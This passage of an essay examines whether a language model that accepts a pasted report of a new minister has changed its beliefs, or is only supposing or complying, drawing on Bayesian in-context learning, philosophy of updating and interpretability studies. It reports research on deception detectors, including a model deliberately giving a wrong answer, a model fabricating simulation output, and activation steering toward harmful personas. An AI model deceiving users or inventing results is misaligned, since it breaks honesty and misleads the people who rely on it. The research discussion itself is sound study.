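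These conversations differ from the minister example in that nobody gave the model evidence that it was a god. We can learn little about whether a belief has gone from a mark that flips without evidence. The mark would be more informative if it flipped only when there was good evidence.

### What would favour masking or loss

Measurements at t2 cannot show that the disposition in the weights is gone, but experiments can help determine whether the readiness to name A in this conversation is gone or only masked. The results would favour masking if the model named B but kept marking "A is the minister" as true and drawing conclusions from it, or if an irrelevant paragraph or a new wording brought A back. They would favour loss if the model stopped marking the claim as true, if changing that mark also changed the letters and guest lists, and if only new evidence restored A.

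One could test this by giving a model the claim that B is the minister in four forms: a reliable report, a report from a source the model has reason to distrust, an instruction to pretend, and a story. The researcher would track the mark for "A is the minister" in each case, using a probe that had passed the opposite-day check, and then alter the mark to see whether the model's plans changed. If the mark flipped equally in all four cases, it would be following the text rather than the evidence. If it flipped only for the reliable report, and the plans changed with it, there would be little reason to think that the readiness to name A was still there, only masked.

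## Is learning in context a change of belief or inference from a fixed starting point?

Even if the model is no longer ready to name A by t2, someone could still deny that it changed its mind. The same weights produce "A" without the report and "B" with it, so the model may be applying one unchanging rule to two inputs. A calculator doesn't change its mind when it gives 4 for 2 + 2 and 5 for 2 + 3. Computer scientists have described this rule in language models as inference from a fixed set of starting probabilities. But some philosophers think rational people form their beliefs in much the same way, and those people do change their minds.

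### Working out what kind of text this is

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, wanted to explain why a model that has only learned to continue ordinary text can learn from a list of worked examples. Such lists differ from ordinary text. A short biography usually goes from a name to a nationality and then an occupation, but the prompt about Einstein, Gandhi and Curie jumps from "German" to the next name, "Mahatma Gandhi".

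Their explanation is that each training document has a hidden "concept" that shapes all of it, such as the usual pattern of a short biography. To predict the later sentences well, a model has to infer the concept from the earlier ones. It does the same with a prompt. If $x$ is the context, $y$ a possible continuation and $c$ a concept, the prediction is

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_c p(y \mid c, x)\, p(c \mid x), \qquad p(c \mid x) \propto p(x \mid c)\, p(c).$$

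The model predicts what comes next by averaging the predictions each concept would give, weighted by the concept's probability given the context. That probability is the posterior, $p(c \mid x)$. The prior, $p(c)$, is the concept's probability before the model reads any of the context. Training sets the prior, and the context changes only the posterior.

Xie and colleagues proved that the right concept comes to outweigh its rivals if the examples carry enough information to overcome the confusion caused by the unnatural jumps between them. After $n$ examples, the weight of a rival concept $c$ relative to the right one changes by a factor of $e^{n r_n(c)}$, where $r_n(c)$ is the average log ratio of the probability the rival gives each example to the probability the right concept gives it. If the rival makes each example half as likely as the right concept does, ten examples cut its relative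 weight to 1/1,024 of its starting value.

The proof assumes that the model has learned the distribution of its training text exactly, and that a simple kind of random process generated the text. Xie and colleagues also trained small networks on such artificial documents, and the networks did better with more examples and with longer ones, as the theory predicts. But larger networks learned better in context than smaller ones that predicted the training text equally well. The theory covers only the training text, so it doesn't explain this difference.

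### The minister in numbers

The same arithmetic works if the hidden fact is whether A has left office. Suppose that the model starts with a probability of 0.05 that A has left. A report like the one the user pastes in would turn up with probability 0.9 if A had left and 0.02 if A hadn't. After one report, the probability that A has left is

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.9}{0.05 \times 0.9 + 0.95 \times 0.02} = \frac{0.045}{0.064} \approx 0.70.$$

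A second, independent report raises the probability to about 0.99. If the second report merely copied the first, the probability would stay at 0.70. If the story came only from a careless website that would print it with probability 0.6 even if A were still in office, the probability would rise only from 0.05 to about 0.07. Clearing the context returns it to 0.05 in every case.

At t2 the model would still give A's departure a probability of 0.05 without a report, so its prior hasn't changed. But its probability given everything in the context has changed, and that probability determines who gets the letter. Anyone who says the model never changed its mind must be identifying its belief with the prior, or with the whole rule that maps evidence to probabilities. We don't usually identify people's opinions with such rules, because being disposed to form a belief is different from having it,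 a distinction Audi draws.

This response assumes that something in the model corresponds to the posterior, and there is evidence for that in simple cases. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six openly available models sequences from 40 hidden Markov models, which are processes that move between hidden states and emit symbols. An ideal observer who sees only the symbols can work out how probable each hidden state is. The researchers could read these probabilities off the models' activations with a linear formula, which accounted for 83% to 99% of the variation at the best layer. The models also seem to use these probabilities as a running posterior. When the researchers replaced the part of the activations that the formula used with suitable values, the models predicted about as well as before, while control interventions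 made the predictions much worse.

Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026), in *Stories in Space*, tracked a similar change in ordinary prose. After each sentence of a story, they asked a model how happy or sad the story was, on a scale from 0 to 10. In one story, the happiness rating fell when the hero dropped into a hole and recovered when he rescued the creatures trapped there. The researchers could predict the ratings from activations recorded while the model read the story, before anyone had asked about happiness. This suggests that a model can already be in the relevant state before it gets a question that depends on that state. The result gives some support to the claim that the model in the example has taken in the news at t1, before it writes to B, although the mood of a story isn't a fact like who the minister is.

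### How fixed is the starting point?

The simple picture puts the prior in the weights and the evidence in the context. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, complicated this by steering models' activations while also giving them examples. They express the probability of a concept $c$ against its opposite $c'$ as log odds:

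$$\log \frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c' \mid x)} = \log \frac{p(c)}{p(c')} + \log \frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x \mid c')}.$$

On their account, examples in the context add to the last term, which measures the evidence, and steering changes the prior term.

They tested this with five personas that models don't normally adopt, including a psychopath and a moral nihilist. The context contained up to 128 exchanges in which the assistant had answered yes-or-no questions as that persona would. The model then answered a new question. With few examples, it answered as usual. As the number of examples grew, its answers changed quite suddenly and then levelled off, giving an S-shaped curve. Steering moved the curve left or right. The researchers fitted the formula to some steering strengths and used it to predict Llama-3.1-8B's answers at others. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the actual answers.

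If steering worked this way in the minister example, it could raise the starting probability that A has left from 0.05 to 0.30, and a single report would then raise it to 0.95 instead of 0.70. The weights would be the same in both cases. So the starting point in this sense depends on more than the weights, and a change to it can be temporary, lasting only as long as the researcher keeps steering.

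Other mechanisms could produce the same S-shaped curves, so the close fit doesn't prove that the model stores a prior and adds evidence to it. The fitted formula also differs somewhat from Bayes' theorem for independent examples, under which ten examples would provide ten times as much evidence as one. In the formula, evidence grows more slowly than the number of examples. For instance, it might take four times as many examples to provide twice as much evidence.

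Training can also be described as inference. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on several artificial tasks, including predicting the next ball drawn from an urn from the previous draws. Some networks behaved as if the urn had to be one from their training, while others behaved as if it could contain any mixture of balls. Networks trained on a greater variety of urns tended towards the second strategy, but longer training could bring them back to the first.

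This matters in the minister example because no evidence can raise a probability of zero. If a model treated the ministers named in its training text as the only possible ones, and B wasn't among them, no report could lead it to conclude that B was the minister. A model that accepts the news must have started by giving some probability to ministers it had never read about.

Wurgaft and colleagues could predict the networks' outputs throughout training by treating training itself as Bayesian updating. In their account, the learner starts out preferring the simpler of two strategies, and the training data then shift that preference. The finished weights therefore result from inference from an earlier starting point. If that description is right, the fact that reading the report is inference from a starting point doesn't show that it leaves the model's beliefs unchanged, because the same argument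 would show that training leaves them unchanged too.

### Do models update by the right amount?

A model might respond to evidence without closely following Bayes' theorem. Imran and colleagues compared how much a model's log odds changed with how much the theorem required them to change, for 6,460 combinations of claims, evidence and earlier conversation. The two were positively correlated in every model, with coefficients from 0.48 to 0.74 in the ten models they report in detail, and larger models tended to do better. But the log odds changed too little in every model. In Llama 3.1 8B, the observed change was on average about 0.46 of the required change.

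If the model in the example had the same shortfall, one report would raise the probability that A has left from 0.05 to about 0.23, not 0.70, and the model would still rate A as probably the minister. The study covers only models that have at most about 15 billion parameters and have not had the second phase of training, so today's chatbots may do better. It also measures a model's credence by the probability the model gives to certain words, and the researchers say it is unclear whether this matches the beliefs that would guide action.

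More recent models can do very well if they have time to reason. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) invented a scientific task in which a model identifies a protein from a series of experiments. The prompt gives the prior probability of each of eight kinds of protein and all the information needed to calculate how likely each result is. When the models had to answer at once, their final probability for the right protein was, on average, at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal reasoner's. With reasoning switched on, they came close to the exact posterior, and Gemma-4-31B matched the ideal reasoner throughout.

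In a harder version with no exact solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified the need for a simulation but couldn't run one, so it made up the output. Once it could run code, it wrote a working simulation and got close to the right probabilities.

These models reach the right answer by writing out Bayes' theorem and doing the arithmetic, with only occasional mistakes. Xie and colleagues described a different process, in which the network weighs hypotheses internally as it predicts the next token. The prompt also states the prior, so the test shows that a model can reason from a starting point it is given, but not that its weights contain a good one.

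Another of Filbry and colleagues' tests is directly relevant to whether the weights contain a single starting point. Suppose a model says in one conversation that A is still the minister with probability 0.95, and in another that A has left with probability 0.15. Someone who held both opinions would pay up to 0.95 for a bet that pays 1 if A is still the minister, and up to 0.15 for a bet that pays 1 if A has left. Exactly one bet will pay, so buying both at those prices means spending 1.10 to get back 1. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book, and someone would accept one only if their probabilities broke the basic rules of probability.

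Filbry and colleagues looked for Dutch books, combinations of bets that guarantee a loss, in three models' forecasts of future events, using 30 sets of questions. When they asked each question in a separate conversation, more than half of the sets usually produced one. When they asked the questions together, only 10% of the sets did for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and only one set did for Gemma. They suggest that the models can apply the rules of probability but lack a common representation that persists across conversations.

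If so, the model's opinions are consistent with each other mainly within a conversation, and it is misleading to describe the weights as holding one settled set of opinions from which every conversation starts. This weakens the case for treating the starting point as what the model really believes and everything later as mere calculation from it.

### Fixed standards and changing beliefs

The usual rule for updating beliefs in probability theory is conditionalization. When you learn $E$, your new credence in any claim should equal your old credence in it given $E$. Meacham, in *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization*, discusses a rival rule. It starts from an "ur-prior", a function $up$ that fixes what you should believe given any body of evidence. Your credence at any time should be

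$$cr(H) = up(H \mid E_{\text{now}}),$$

where $E_{\text{now}}$ is the evidence you have at that time. Philosophers disagree about what an ur-prior is. It might be the credences you should have with no evidence at all, the credences you began with, or your standards for judging evidence.

The two rules differ when someone loses evidence. In Meacham's example, you learn that a fair coin landed heads, and later forget how it landed. It seems your credence in heads should go back to about a half. Under conditionalization, however, once you are certain of something you must stay certain of it, because forgetting gives you no new evidence that could lower your credence. Ur-prior conditionalization returns your credence to about a half, since you no longer have the evidence about the coin.

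Here is how the two rules apply to the probability that A has left:

| Time | Reports available | Ur-prior conditionalization | Conditionalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any report | None | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| After the first report | One | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| After a second, independent report | Two | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| In a new conversation | None | 0.05 | 0.99 |

An ideal version of the model in the example fits the ur-prior rule exactly, with its weights corresponding to $up$ and its context to $E_{\text{now}}$. On this theory, a person who reads both reports goes from thinking that A is almost certainly the minister to thinking that A has almost certainly left. This person has clearly changed their mind, even though their ur-prior stayed the same. Under the rule, they must also go back to 0.05 if they lose all trace of the reports, so the return to A at t3 isn't evidence against a change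 of belief.

The model's weights don't perfectly match an ur-prior, which is supposed to exclude the evidence someone has acquired. The weights already reflect a great deal of evidence, including all the training text that named A as the minister. A person who lost all their evidence about politics would have no reason to name A. The model at t3 is more like someone who has forgotten only the last ten minutes and can't lose their earlier evidence.

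Not everyone accepts the ur-prior rule, either. One can defend conditionalization by saying that it describes ideal thinkers, who never lose evidence. Meacham also mentions a bolder defence, that you ought to stay certain of heads even after forgetting the toss. On that view, the return to A is a failure of rationality, but a failure at t3 wouldn't show that there was no belief at t2.

Hedden argues in *Time-Slice Rationality* that what you ought to believe at a time never depends directly on what you believed at other times. Earlier beliefs matter only through their effects on your present state of mind. Hedden compares a physicist who switches between interpretations of quantum mechanics all day, for no reason, with a conference where different physicists hold those same interpretations. Only the first case seems irrational. Hedden thinks this is because the physicists at the conference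 have different evidence, while the one who keeps switching has the same evidence all day. Most people would instead say that we have to be consistent with our past selves but not with other people.

A language model follows Hedden's principle, whether or not it should. Nothing about what it thought before affects its next answer except the messages in the context. If the user deleted the report and the model's replies about B, the model would return to its starting point. If the user inserted a fake reply in which the model seemed to have checked the report, the context would be the same as if the model had written that reply itself.

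Hedden's main argument comes from puzzles about personal identity. A machine scans a traveller in New York, destroys her body and creates two exact copies, one in Los Angeles and one in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either copy is the original traveller. Yet if the copy in Los Angeles learns something new, we can tell what she ought to believe from her evidence, without first settling who she is.

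Similarly, thousands of conversations can begin from the same weights, and only one of them might contain the report. On Hedden's principle, the model should name B in that conversation and A in the others, whether we think of the conversations as one believer or many. Hedden's view therefore answers the complaint that a rational believer would have carried the news over to the next conversation, but it leaves open whether the states in these conversations are beliefs.

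### The road to Shangri-La

The best-known test case for these theories comes from Frank Arntzenius's paper "Some Problems for Conditionalization and Reflection" (2003), and the blog post *I'm certain that I went by the Mountains* retells it. Two paths lead to Shangri-La, one by the mountains and one by the sea, and a fair coin decides which you take. By law, you may enter only if, once inside, you no longer know which way you came. If you go by the sea, the guardians will replace your memories of it with false memories of the mountains as you enter. If you go by the mountains, they will leave your memory alone.

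Suppose that the coin sends you by the mountains. On the way you can see them, so you are certain of your route. Once inside, you remember the mountains perfectly well, but you realise that you would seem to remember them in either case. It seems that your credence should fall to a half, even though you haven't forgotten anything. With $M$ for the mountain route and $R$ for seeming to remember it, the ur-prior rule gives

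$$up(M \mid R) = \frac{0.5 \times 1}{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 1} = 0.5.$$

If you updated by conditionalization, you would stay certain. The case shows that you can rationally go from certainty to doubt without discovering anything new about the route.

Weatherson (2015), in *Memory, Belief and Time*, uses a variant of the story to argue that your present state doesn't determine your evidence. A fact about the past can itself be evidence you have kept, so you don't always have to infer the past from how things seem now. Podgorski (2016) also defends norms that apply over time, and sketches a version that focuses on processes of thought.

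Neither view makes the model's return to A look clearly irrational. Unlike Weatherson's traveller, who has kept something from the journey, the model at t3 has kept nothing from the earlier conversation. And if rationality governs processes of thought, we can assess how the model reads the report and draws conclusions from it at t1, but no such process leads from t2 to t3. The model returns to A because a different computation begins without the report, not because it reconsidered the report and rejected it.

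### A starting point about text

The parallel with people has a serious weakness. An ur-prior is about what the world is like, but the prior in Xie and colleagues' theory is about what documents are like, such as how often a text follows the pattern of a biography. A model trained to continue text needs to estimate how a document containing a report is likely to go on, which can be very different from estimating how likely the report is to be true.

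Suppose, for illustration, that documents containing such a report go on to call B the minister 97% of the time if the report is true and 95% of the time if it is false, since false stories tend to be consistent too. Even if the model's posterior that A has left is only 0.70, its probability of continuing with "B" will be

$$0.70 \times 0.97 + 0.30 \times 0.95 \approx 0.96.$$

The answer "B" would then be almost no evidence of whether the model believed the report, because it would have answered much the same way about a story it thought was false.

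One reply is that text depends on the world. News articles name B because B is the minister, so keeping track of who holds the post helps a model predict news text. The models that Balcells and colleagues studied represented the hidden states that produced the symbols, as well as the symbols themselves. Who the minister is may be one of the hidden facts that a model infers from a news report. Another reply is that later training can make truth the standard for a model's states, as Hofweber and colleagues allow.

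The Dutch books are evidence for the other view. A set of probabilities about the world is incoherent if it gives 0.95 to A being the minister and 0.15 to A having left. But a set of probabilities about text can be coherent and still lead a model to write "0.95" after one question and "0.15" after another, because the questions are different strings of words. So we would expect incoherence across conversations if the starting point in the weights is mainly a set of probabilities about text. This isn't proof, because wording affects people's answers too.

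This objection is also a problem for the view that the model believed all along that A is the minister. If the fixed starting point is about the world, it works like an ur-prior, and beliefs can change while it stays the same. If it is only about text, it was never the belief that A is the minister, so the fact that it stays the same doesn't show that the model kept that belief. But the conclusion the model draws from the report might also be only about text, so this second possibility doesn't support the view that the model changed its mind either. Even if the conclusion is about the world, the model might merely be supposing it for the sake of the conversation.

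### The context as a change to the weights

So far we have treated the weights as fixed. But Dherin and colleagues showed that a context acts on a transformer block like a small change to its weights, so it is partly right to say that reading the report alters the model's standing dispositions. Their derivation is short, and following it shows why this is only partly right.

In a block, attention produces a list of numbers for the token $x$ that the block is processing, and the next step multiplies this list by a grid of weights, $W$. Let $A_0$ be the list that attention produces without the context, $A_1$ the list with the context, and $\Delta A = A_1 - A_0$ the difference that the context makes. We want a change $\Delta W$ that gives the same result without the context as the original weights give with it:

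$$(W + \Delta W)A_0 = W A_1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta W A_0 = W \Delta A.$$

Many changes satisfy this equation, but the smallest one is

$$\Delta W = \frac{(W \Delta A)\,A_0^{\top}}{|A_0|^2}.$$

Multiplying the change by $A_0$ gives $W\Delta A$, as required, because $A_0^{\top}A_0 = |A_0|^2$. The change has rank one, so each of its columns is a multiple of the same list, $W\Delta A$. It has no effect on inputs at right angles to $A_0$. The formula works whenever $A_0$ isn't zero.

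For a small example, let

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \quad A_0 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \text{which gives} \quad \Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

With the context, the block computes $WA_1 = (1, 2)$. Without it, the changed weights turn $A_0$ into $(1, 2)$ as well.

Now take a second query with the same context, where $A_0 = (0, 1)$ and $A_1 = (1, 1)$. The right result is again $(1, 2)$, but the change we have just found gives $(0, 2)$, the same as if there were no context. The second query needs a different change:

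$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If the first query were "Who is the minister?" and the second were "Where should this letter go?", a model with only the first change would name the new minister correctly but still send the letter to A. We would not say that this model had learned about the new minister.

Adding the two changes together happens to work for both queries, but it fails for a third, with $A_0 = A_1 = (1, 1)$, to which the context makes no difference. The right result is $(1, 2)$, whereas the combined change gives $(2, 4)$. A single grid of weights can't in general reproduce what a context does to every query.

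*A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the result to every position in the text and every block, in a more realistic version of the network. It also finds that each position needs its own change, so a context corresponds to many edited models, a different one for each token the model processes.

That seems to count against treating the change as a standing disposition. We expect one belief about the minister to explain the answer, the letter and the guest list, but each of these changes applies to only one step in producing one of them. The changes are also only theoretical.

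However, we can look for the disposition in the whole family of changes instead of in any single one. A glass breaks into different pieces depending on where you hit it, but its fragility is a single disposition. Likewise, once the report is in the context, every query the user might send has a definite corresponding change, whether or not the user sends it.

Dherin and colleagues also work through a simplified kind of attention in which this unity is easy to see. The change then has the form

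$$\Delta_x W = W\,\Delta(C)\,P_x,$$

where $\Delta(C)$ depends only on the context and $P_x$ only on the query. One fixed summary of the report takes part in every answer, and the query determines how. Ordinary attention doesn't split up so neatly, but the network still computes a set of numbers for each token of the report, and all later tokens draw on the same set. These stored numbers, together with the unchanged weights, are a better candidate for the standing state than any of the equivalent weight changes. They remain available between one question and the next, and they go when the context goes.

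The equivalence also doesn't show by itself that the model has learned anything. It holds for any context, including gibberish, and even for an untrained network with random weights. Dherin and colleagues show that the changes produced by successive tokens can be written as steps of gradient descent, the method used in training, but they note that any series of added changes can be written that way. Their experiments give better evidence of learning. In small networks that had learned to fit straight-line relationships, the implied changes reduced errors much as real training on the same examples did, and pointed in similar directions.

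They also tried to replace the whole family with one permanent change, which they call a "thought patch". They calculated the exact changes for a sample of queries and found the single grid that came closest to reproducing them all. For a network with one block, a patch based on 100 queries worked nearly as well as the context itself, even on queries outside the sample. If a patch made from the report about B worked as well in a large language model, someone could add it to the weights permanently, and the model would name B in every new conversation without being given the report.

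## How can a revised belief be told from a supposition or from compliance?

If a manager asks an assistant to assume that B is the minister, the assistant can write to B, take A off the guest list and work out which other plans need changing. Afterwards the assistant goes back to treating A as the minister, despite having no new evidence against B. This is supposition, which means treating a claim as true for the sake of reasoning without believing it. The revision in the running example follows the same pattern, so the model may only have supposed that B was the minister.

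Probability theory makes this objection stronger. Under conditionalization, learning $E$ and merely supposing it lead to the same credence in any other claim $H$:

$$cr_{\text{learning } E}(H) = cr(H \mid E) = cr_{\text{supposing } E}(H).$$

Someone who has learned that B is the minister and someone who is only supposing it will agree that a certain permit needs B's signature, and about everything else that follows from B's appointment. They differ in how probable they think the appointment is. We therefore can't use the letter and the guest list to tell whether the model has learned of the appointment or is supposing it. An assistant who gave the appointment a probability of 0.05 before supposing it still gives it 0.05 while supposing it, and would still refuse to bet on it at even odds.

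Compliance is a simpler explanation. Training rewards chatbots for replies people like, and a user who pastes in a report about B and then asks for a letter to the minister wants it to go to B. A typist can address a letter to whomever the boss names without having an opinion about who the minister is. The model might also treat the report as the start of a scenario and play along.

### Why role-play is hard to rule out

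*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes the same problem in research on lying. (This is Lewis Smith, not the Michael Smith of Smith's test.) A deception detector is a method for telling when an AI system is trying to give someone a false belief. To test one, researchers need clear examples of a model saying something it believes is false. They often ask the model a question in a neutral context, ask it again in a situation that encourages lying, and count the second answer as a lie if it contradicts the first. This assumes that the model kept its original belief. If the new context changed that belief, the second answer was honest, and if the model was playing a part, it may not have been trying to mislead anyone.

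In one scenario from an existing test, the model plays a secret service agent, and the president asks whether some documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro began its reply with "I snap to attention" and added more stage directions between its lines of dialogue. After scenarios from this test, the researchers told the model it could stop role-playing and asked it about itself, and it almost always dropped the role and identified itself as Gemini.

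When the instructions at the start of the conversation said "Pretend you are Qwen", a model from another company, Gemini would call itself Gemini again on request. The same request failed when the instructions simply told Gemini that it was Qwen. Changing its answer then took long questioning with convincing evidence, or contrived prompts like those people use to get round a model's safety training. Smith and colleagues conclude that telling Gemini it was Qwen seems to have changed its belief about itself.

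The researchers considered whether Gemini was just obeying its instructions, and took the "pretend" version as evidence that it wasn't. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because permission to stop role-playing cancels an instruction to pretend but doesn't obviously cancel one that never mentioned pretending. A thoroughly obedient model given the second kind of instruction would also have kept calling itself Qwen.

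Compliance can produce false answers too. In another test, a user asked Gemma 3 27B a multiple-choice question, said that the right answer would help build a biological weapon, and demanded a single letter in reply. Gemma often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately obstructing the user, which a liar would not have admitted. Smith and colleagues think Gemma was trying to follow the format instruction without helping.

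They also explain why these cases are harder than similar ones in animals. We can often work out what a dog believes from what it does, because we know roughly what it wants. With a language model, we may be unsure both what it believes and what it wants. And in a chat, nearly everything the model does is say things, so there is little other behavior to compare with its words.

Measuring the model's internal mark of truth doesn't yet solve the problem, because the mark can change when the model has learned nothing. *When role playing do models believe what they say* had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin, and used a probe to measure how it represented claims that were respectable in their time but are now known to be false. With only a prompt, the model took on the character's identity in every test answer, yet the probe found little movement of these claims towards "true".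 The mark did flip in the long conversations that Lampinen and colleagues studied. In the two main conversations, the researchers replayed existing scripts as though Gemma had written one side, and nothing in the scripts was good evidence for the claims whose marks flipped.

### Why lasting longer isn't enough

Waiting to see whether the change lasts won't show whether the model's answer expresses a belief, a supposition or a wish to please. If the answer depends on the report, the change will end with the context in all three cases.

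Duration is a poor guide in other cases too. A novelist can keep a character's birthday fixed for thirty years without believing that anyone was born that day. A driver's belief about a passing car may last only seconds. A company could make a pretence permanent by starting every conversation with "Pretend that B is the minister". Even a change to the weights can leave something that looks like acting. *When role playing do models believe what they say* also reports training Llama on 300 in-character answers for each historical figure. When a user then asked whether the model was sure of one of the character's false claims, it defended the claim only 14.2% of the time.

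Beliefs and suppositions should behave differently during a conversation. A belief should depend on how good its source is and change if better evidence contradicts it, but a supposition needn't do either. You can suppose that a coin is fair, watch it land heads ten times in a row, and go on supposing it.

How far a change spreads can also help separate belief from compliance. If a model outputs "B" only because the user wants to hear it, the change may not spread to questions the user hasn't raised or to actions the user isn't watching.

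### Supposing, being told and seeing for yourself

*Same Answer, Different Future* (November 2026) comes close to testing this distinction directly, because one of its conditions is a supposition. The researchers led models to the same prediction about a coin in different ways, then showed every model the same new tosses and measured how far its prediction moved.

| Route | What the model gets | Counterpart in the minister example | Tosses it should be worth |
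|---|---|---|---|
| Shown | A record of each toss | Several separate reports | The number in the record |
| Summarized | The number of heads and tails | A note of how many reports there were | The number it states |
| Told | A probability from a source with a stated record of accuracy | The pasted report | Depends on the source |
| Instructed | "Assume that the probability of H for this coin is", followed by a number | "Assume that B is the minister" | Infinitely many |
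| Steered | A change to its activations that imitates a different record | An answer with no text behind it | The number in the record it started from |

A prediction doesn't reveal how much evidence is behind it. An ideal observer who starts out treating every possible bias as equally likely, and then sees $k$ heads in $n$ tosses, gives the next head a probability of

$$p = \frac{k+1}{n+2}.$$

Two predictions can have the same content but different weights. Suppose one observer has seen one head in two tosses and another has seen twenty in forty, and both give heads a probability of 0.5. If the next toss lands heads, the first observer's estimate rises to 3/5, or 0.6, and the second's rises only to 22/43, or about 0.51.

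To measure weight, the researchers added $m$ new tosses and fitted the model's new prediction to

$$p_{\text{post}} = c + a\pi + S\kappa.$$

Here $\pi$ is the proportion of heads that the model first learned about, and $\kappa$ is the proportion in the new tosses. The slope $a$ shows how much the old belief still counts, and $S$ shows how much the new tosses count. The number of tosses that the old belief is worth is then

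$$w = \frac{m\,a}{S}.$$

For the ideal observer, $a = n/(n+m+2)$ and $S = m/(n+m+2)$, so $w = n$. With 64 old tosses ($n$) and 16 new ones ($m$), $a$ is about 0.78, $S$ is about 0.20, and $w$ is 64. A model with $a = 0.50$ and $S = 0.40$ would be giving the 64 old tosses the weight of only 20. If the new tosses have no effect, $S$ is zero and $w$ is infinite, as it should be for a supposition.

The main experiments used nine openly available models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. The models gave a record of 64 tosses the weight of 20 to 53 tosses, depending on the model and the question, and gave a summary of the same tosses the weight of 9 to 151. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. The researchers ran six of the models themselves. In five of those, when a record and a summary had led to almost the same estimate, the two estimates moved apart by factors of 1.6 to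 2.5 after the same sixteen tosses. Which of the two moved further varied.

Most of these models distinguished supposing a probability from being told it. When asked how many heads to expect in the next hundred tosses, none of the six revised a probability they had been instructed to assume. Five did revise a probability that a source had reported, giving the report as much weight as between 11 and 288 tosses. The sixth, Llama-3.1-8B, kept the reported probability as if it were an assumption.

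The models differed in what they revised when the researchers asked instead for the probability that the next toss would be heads, though an ideal observer would give the same answer to both questions. Llama now revised what the source had told it, giving it the weight of 54 tosses, and four of the six models revised the assumption too. So a model can treat the same sentence as a supposition when asked one question and as testimony when asked another. A single question about the minister wouldn't show which the model was doing.

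The distinction was much sharper in three recent commercial models, GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5. None of them revised the assumption under either question. A probability reported by a source carried only as much weight as 0.7 to 2.1 tosses, so the models almost dropped it once they had toss results.

The researchers also varied the quality of the source, which had been right either 95% or 55% of the time on earlier tasks. Suppose that an observer thinks the source is right with probability $r$, and would otherwise have no idea about the coin. If the source reports a probability of $s$, the observer should predict

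$$rs + \frac{1-r}{2}.$$

For a reported probability of 0.75, that is about 0.74 with the good source and 0.64 with the poor one. The observer should also abandon the poor source sooner when the tosses contradict it. On the question about a hundred tosses, only Qwen3-32B did both. After sixteen tosses, its estimate still reflected 83% of the good source's claim but only 45% of the poor one's. Llama did neither, and the other four models did only one. A model can therefore trust a source too much and still give up the claim when evidence contradicts it, which is credulity rather than supposition.

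### An answer without its evidence

*Same Answer, Different Future* proposes that the weights are uneven because the models re-read the evidence for each answer and keep no count of it. One experiment hid the first 48 of 64 tosses from everything that came after the record. Llama had processed the last 16 tosses with access to the earlier ones, so the activations for those 16 could have contained information about the first 48. Yet the belief kept only 29% of its weight. In Qwen3.8-27B, copying the activations from the end of a long record into a short one left the short record with a weight of about 2 tosses, compared with 21 for the long one.

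In two models with 8 billion parameters, new tosses soon undid a steered answer, perhaps because the answer had no text of its own to re-read. That explanation may not hold for every model. After sixteen new tosses, Qwen3.8-27B kept 34% to 61% of a steered answer, compared with 29% of an answer based on a real record of sixteen tosses. This might be because three-quarters of its layers carry forward a running state instead of looking back at the text, but results from one model aren't enough to establish that.

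The near-ideal weights of 58 to 67 came from three models that reasoned in writing before they answered. They wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and worked from the total. They relied on what they had written even when they had miscounted. In 183 cases, a miscount by Qwen3.8-27B implied a different answer from the true count, and in 179 of them the model gave the answer that matched its miscount.

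An answer without its evidence is more like a hunch than a supposition. A supposition persists despite contrary evidence, but the two smaller models gave up their steered answers when they were shown such evidence. This matters in long conversations, because some applications save space by replacing earlier messages with a summary. If three reports about B become the note "The minister is B", the model will still answer "B", but how easily it gives up that answer may depend on the wording of the note rather than on the reports. If the note says "Assume that the minister is B", the model may not give up the answer at all, in which case the summary will have turned a belief into a supposition.

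### Does one belief explain many answers?

If the model believes that B is the minister, that belief should affect its answers to questions nobody had in mind when pasting in the report. *AGM-Bench* tested how far revisions spread, using the AGM theory of belief revision, a set of rules for changing a body of beliefs no more than new information requires. Seven models revised their conclusions in 2,400 artificial logic problems. They nearly always accepted the new information and stayed consistent, but they also gave up beliefs that it didn't affect, as if learning about B had made them unsure who runs the finance ministry. After several revisions in a row, they often kept claims that a later message had withdrawn. The models included o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which are now far behind the best.

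Smolin and Bryan Wilder inferred models' degrees of belief in 500 cases in each of three areas. The model had to judge whether a patient had kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, or which of two groups in a social science experiment would score higher. For each case it answered sixteen separate prompts. Three asked how likely something was, and thirteen asked for a decision, such as whether to test the patient. The researchers assumed that a degree of belief $z$ lay behind all sixteen answers, and that the chance of a "yes" to decision $j$ followed

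$$\log \frac{\Pr(\text{yes}_j)}{1-\Pr(\text{yes}_j)} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \log\frac{z}{1-z}, \qquad \beta_j > 0.$$

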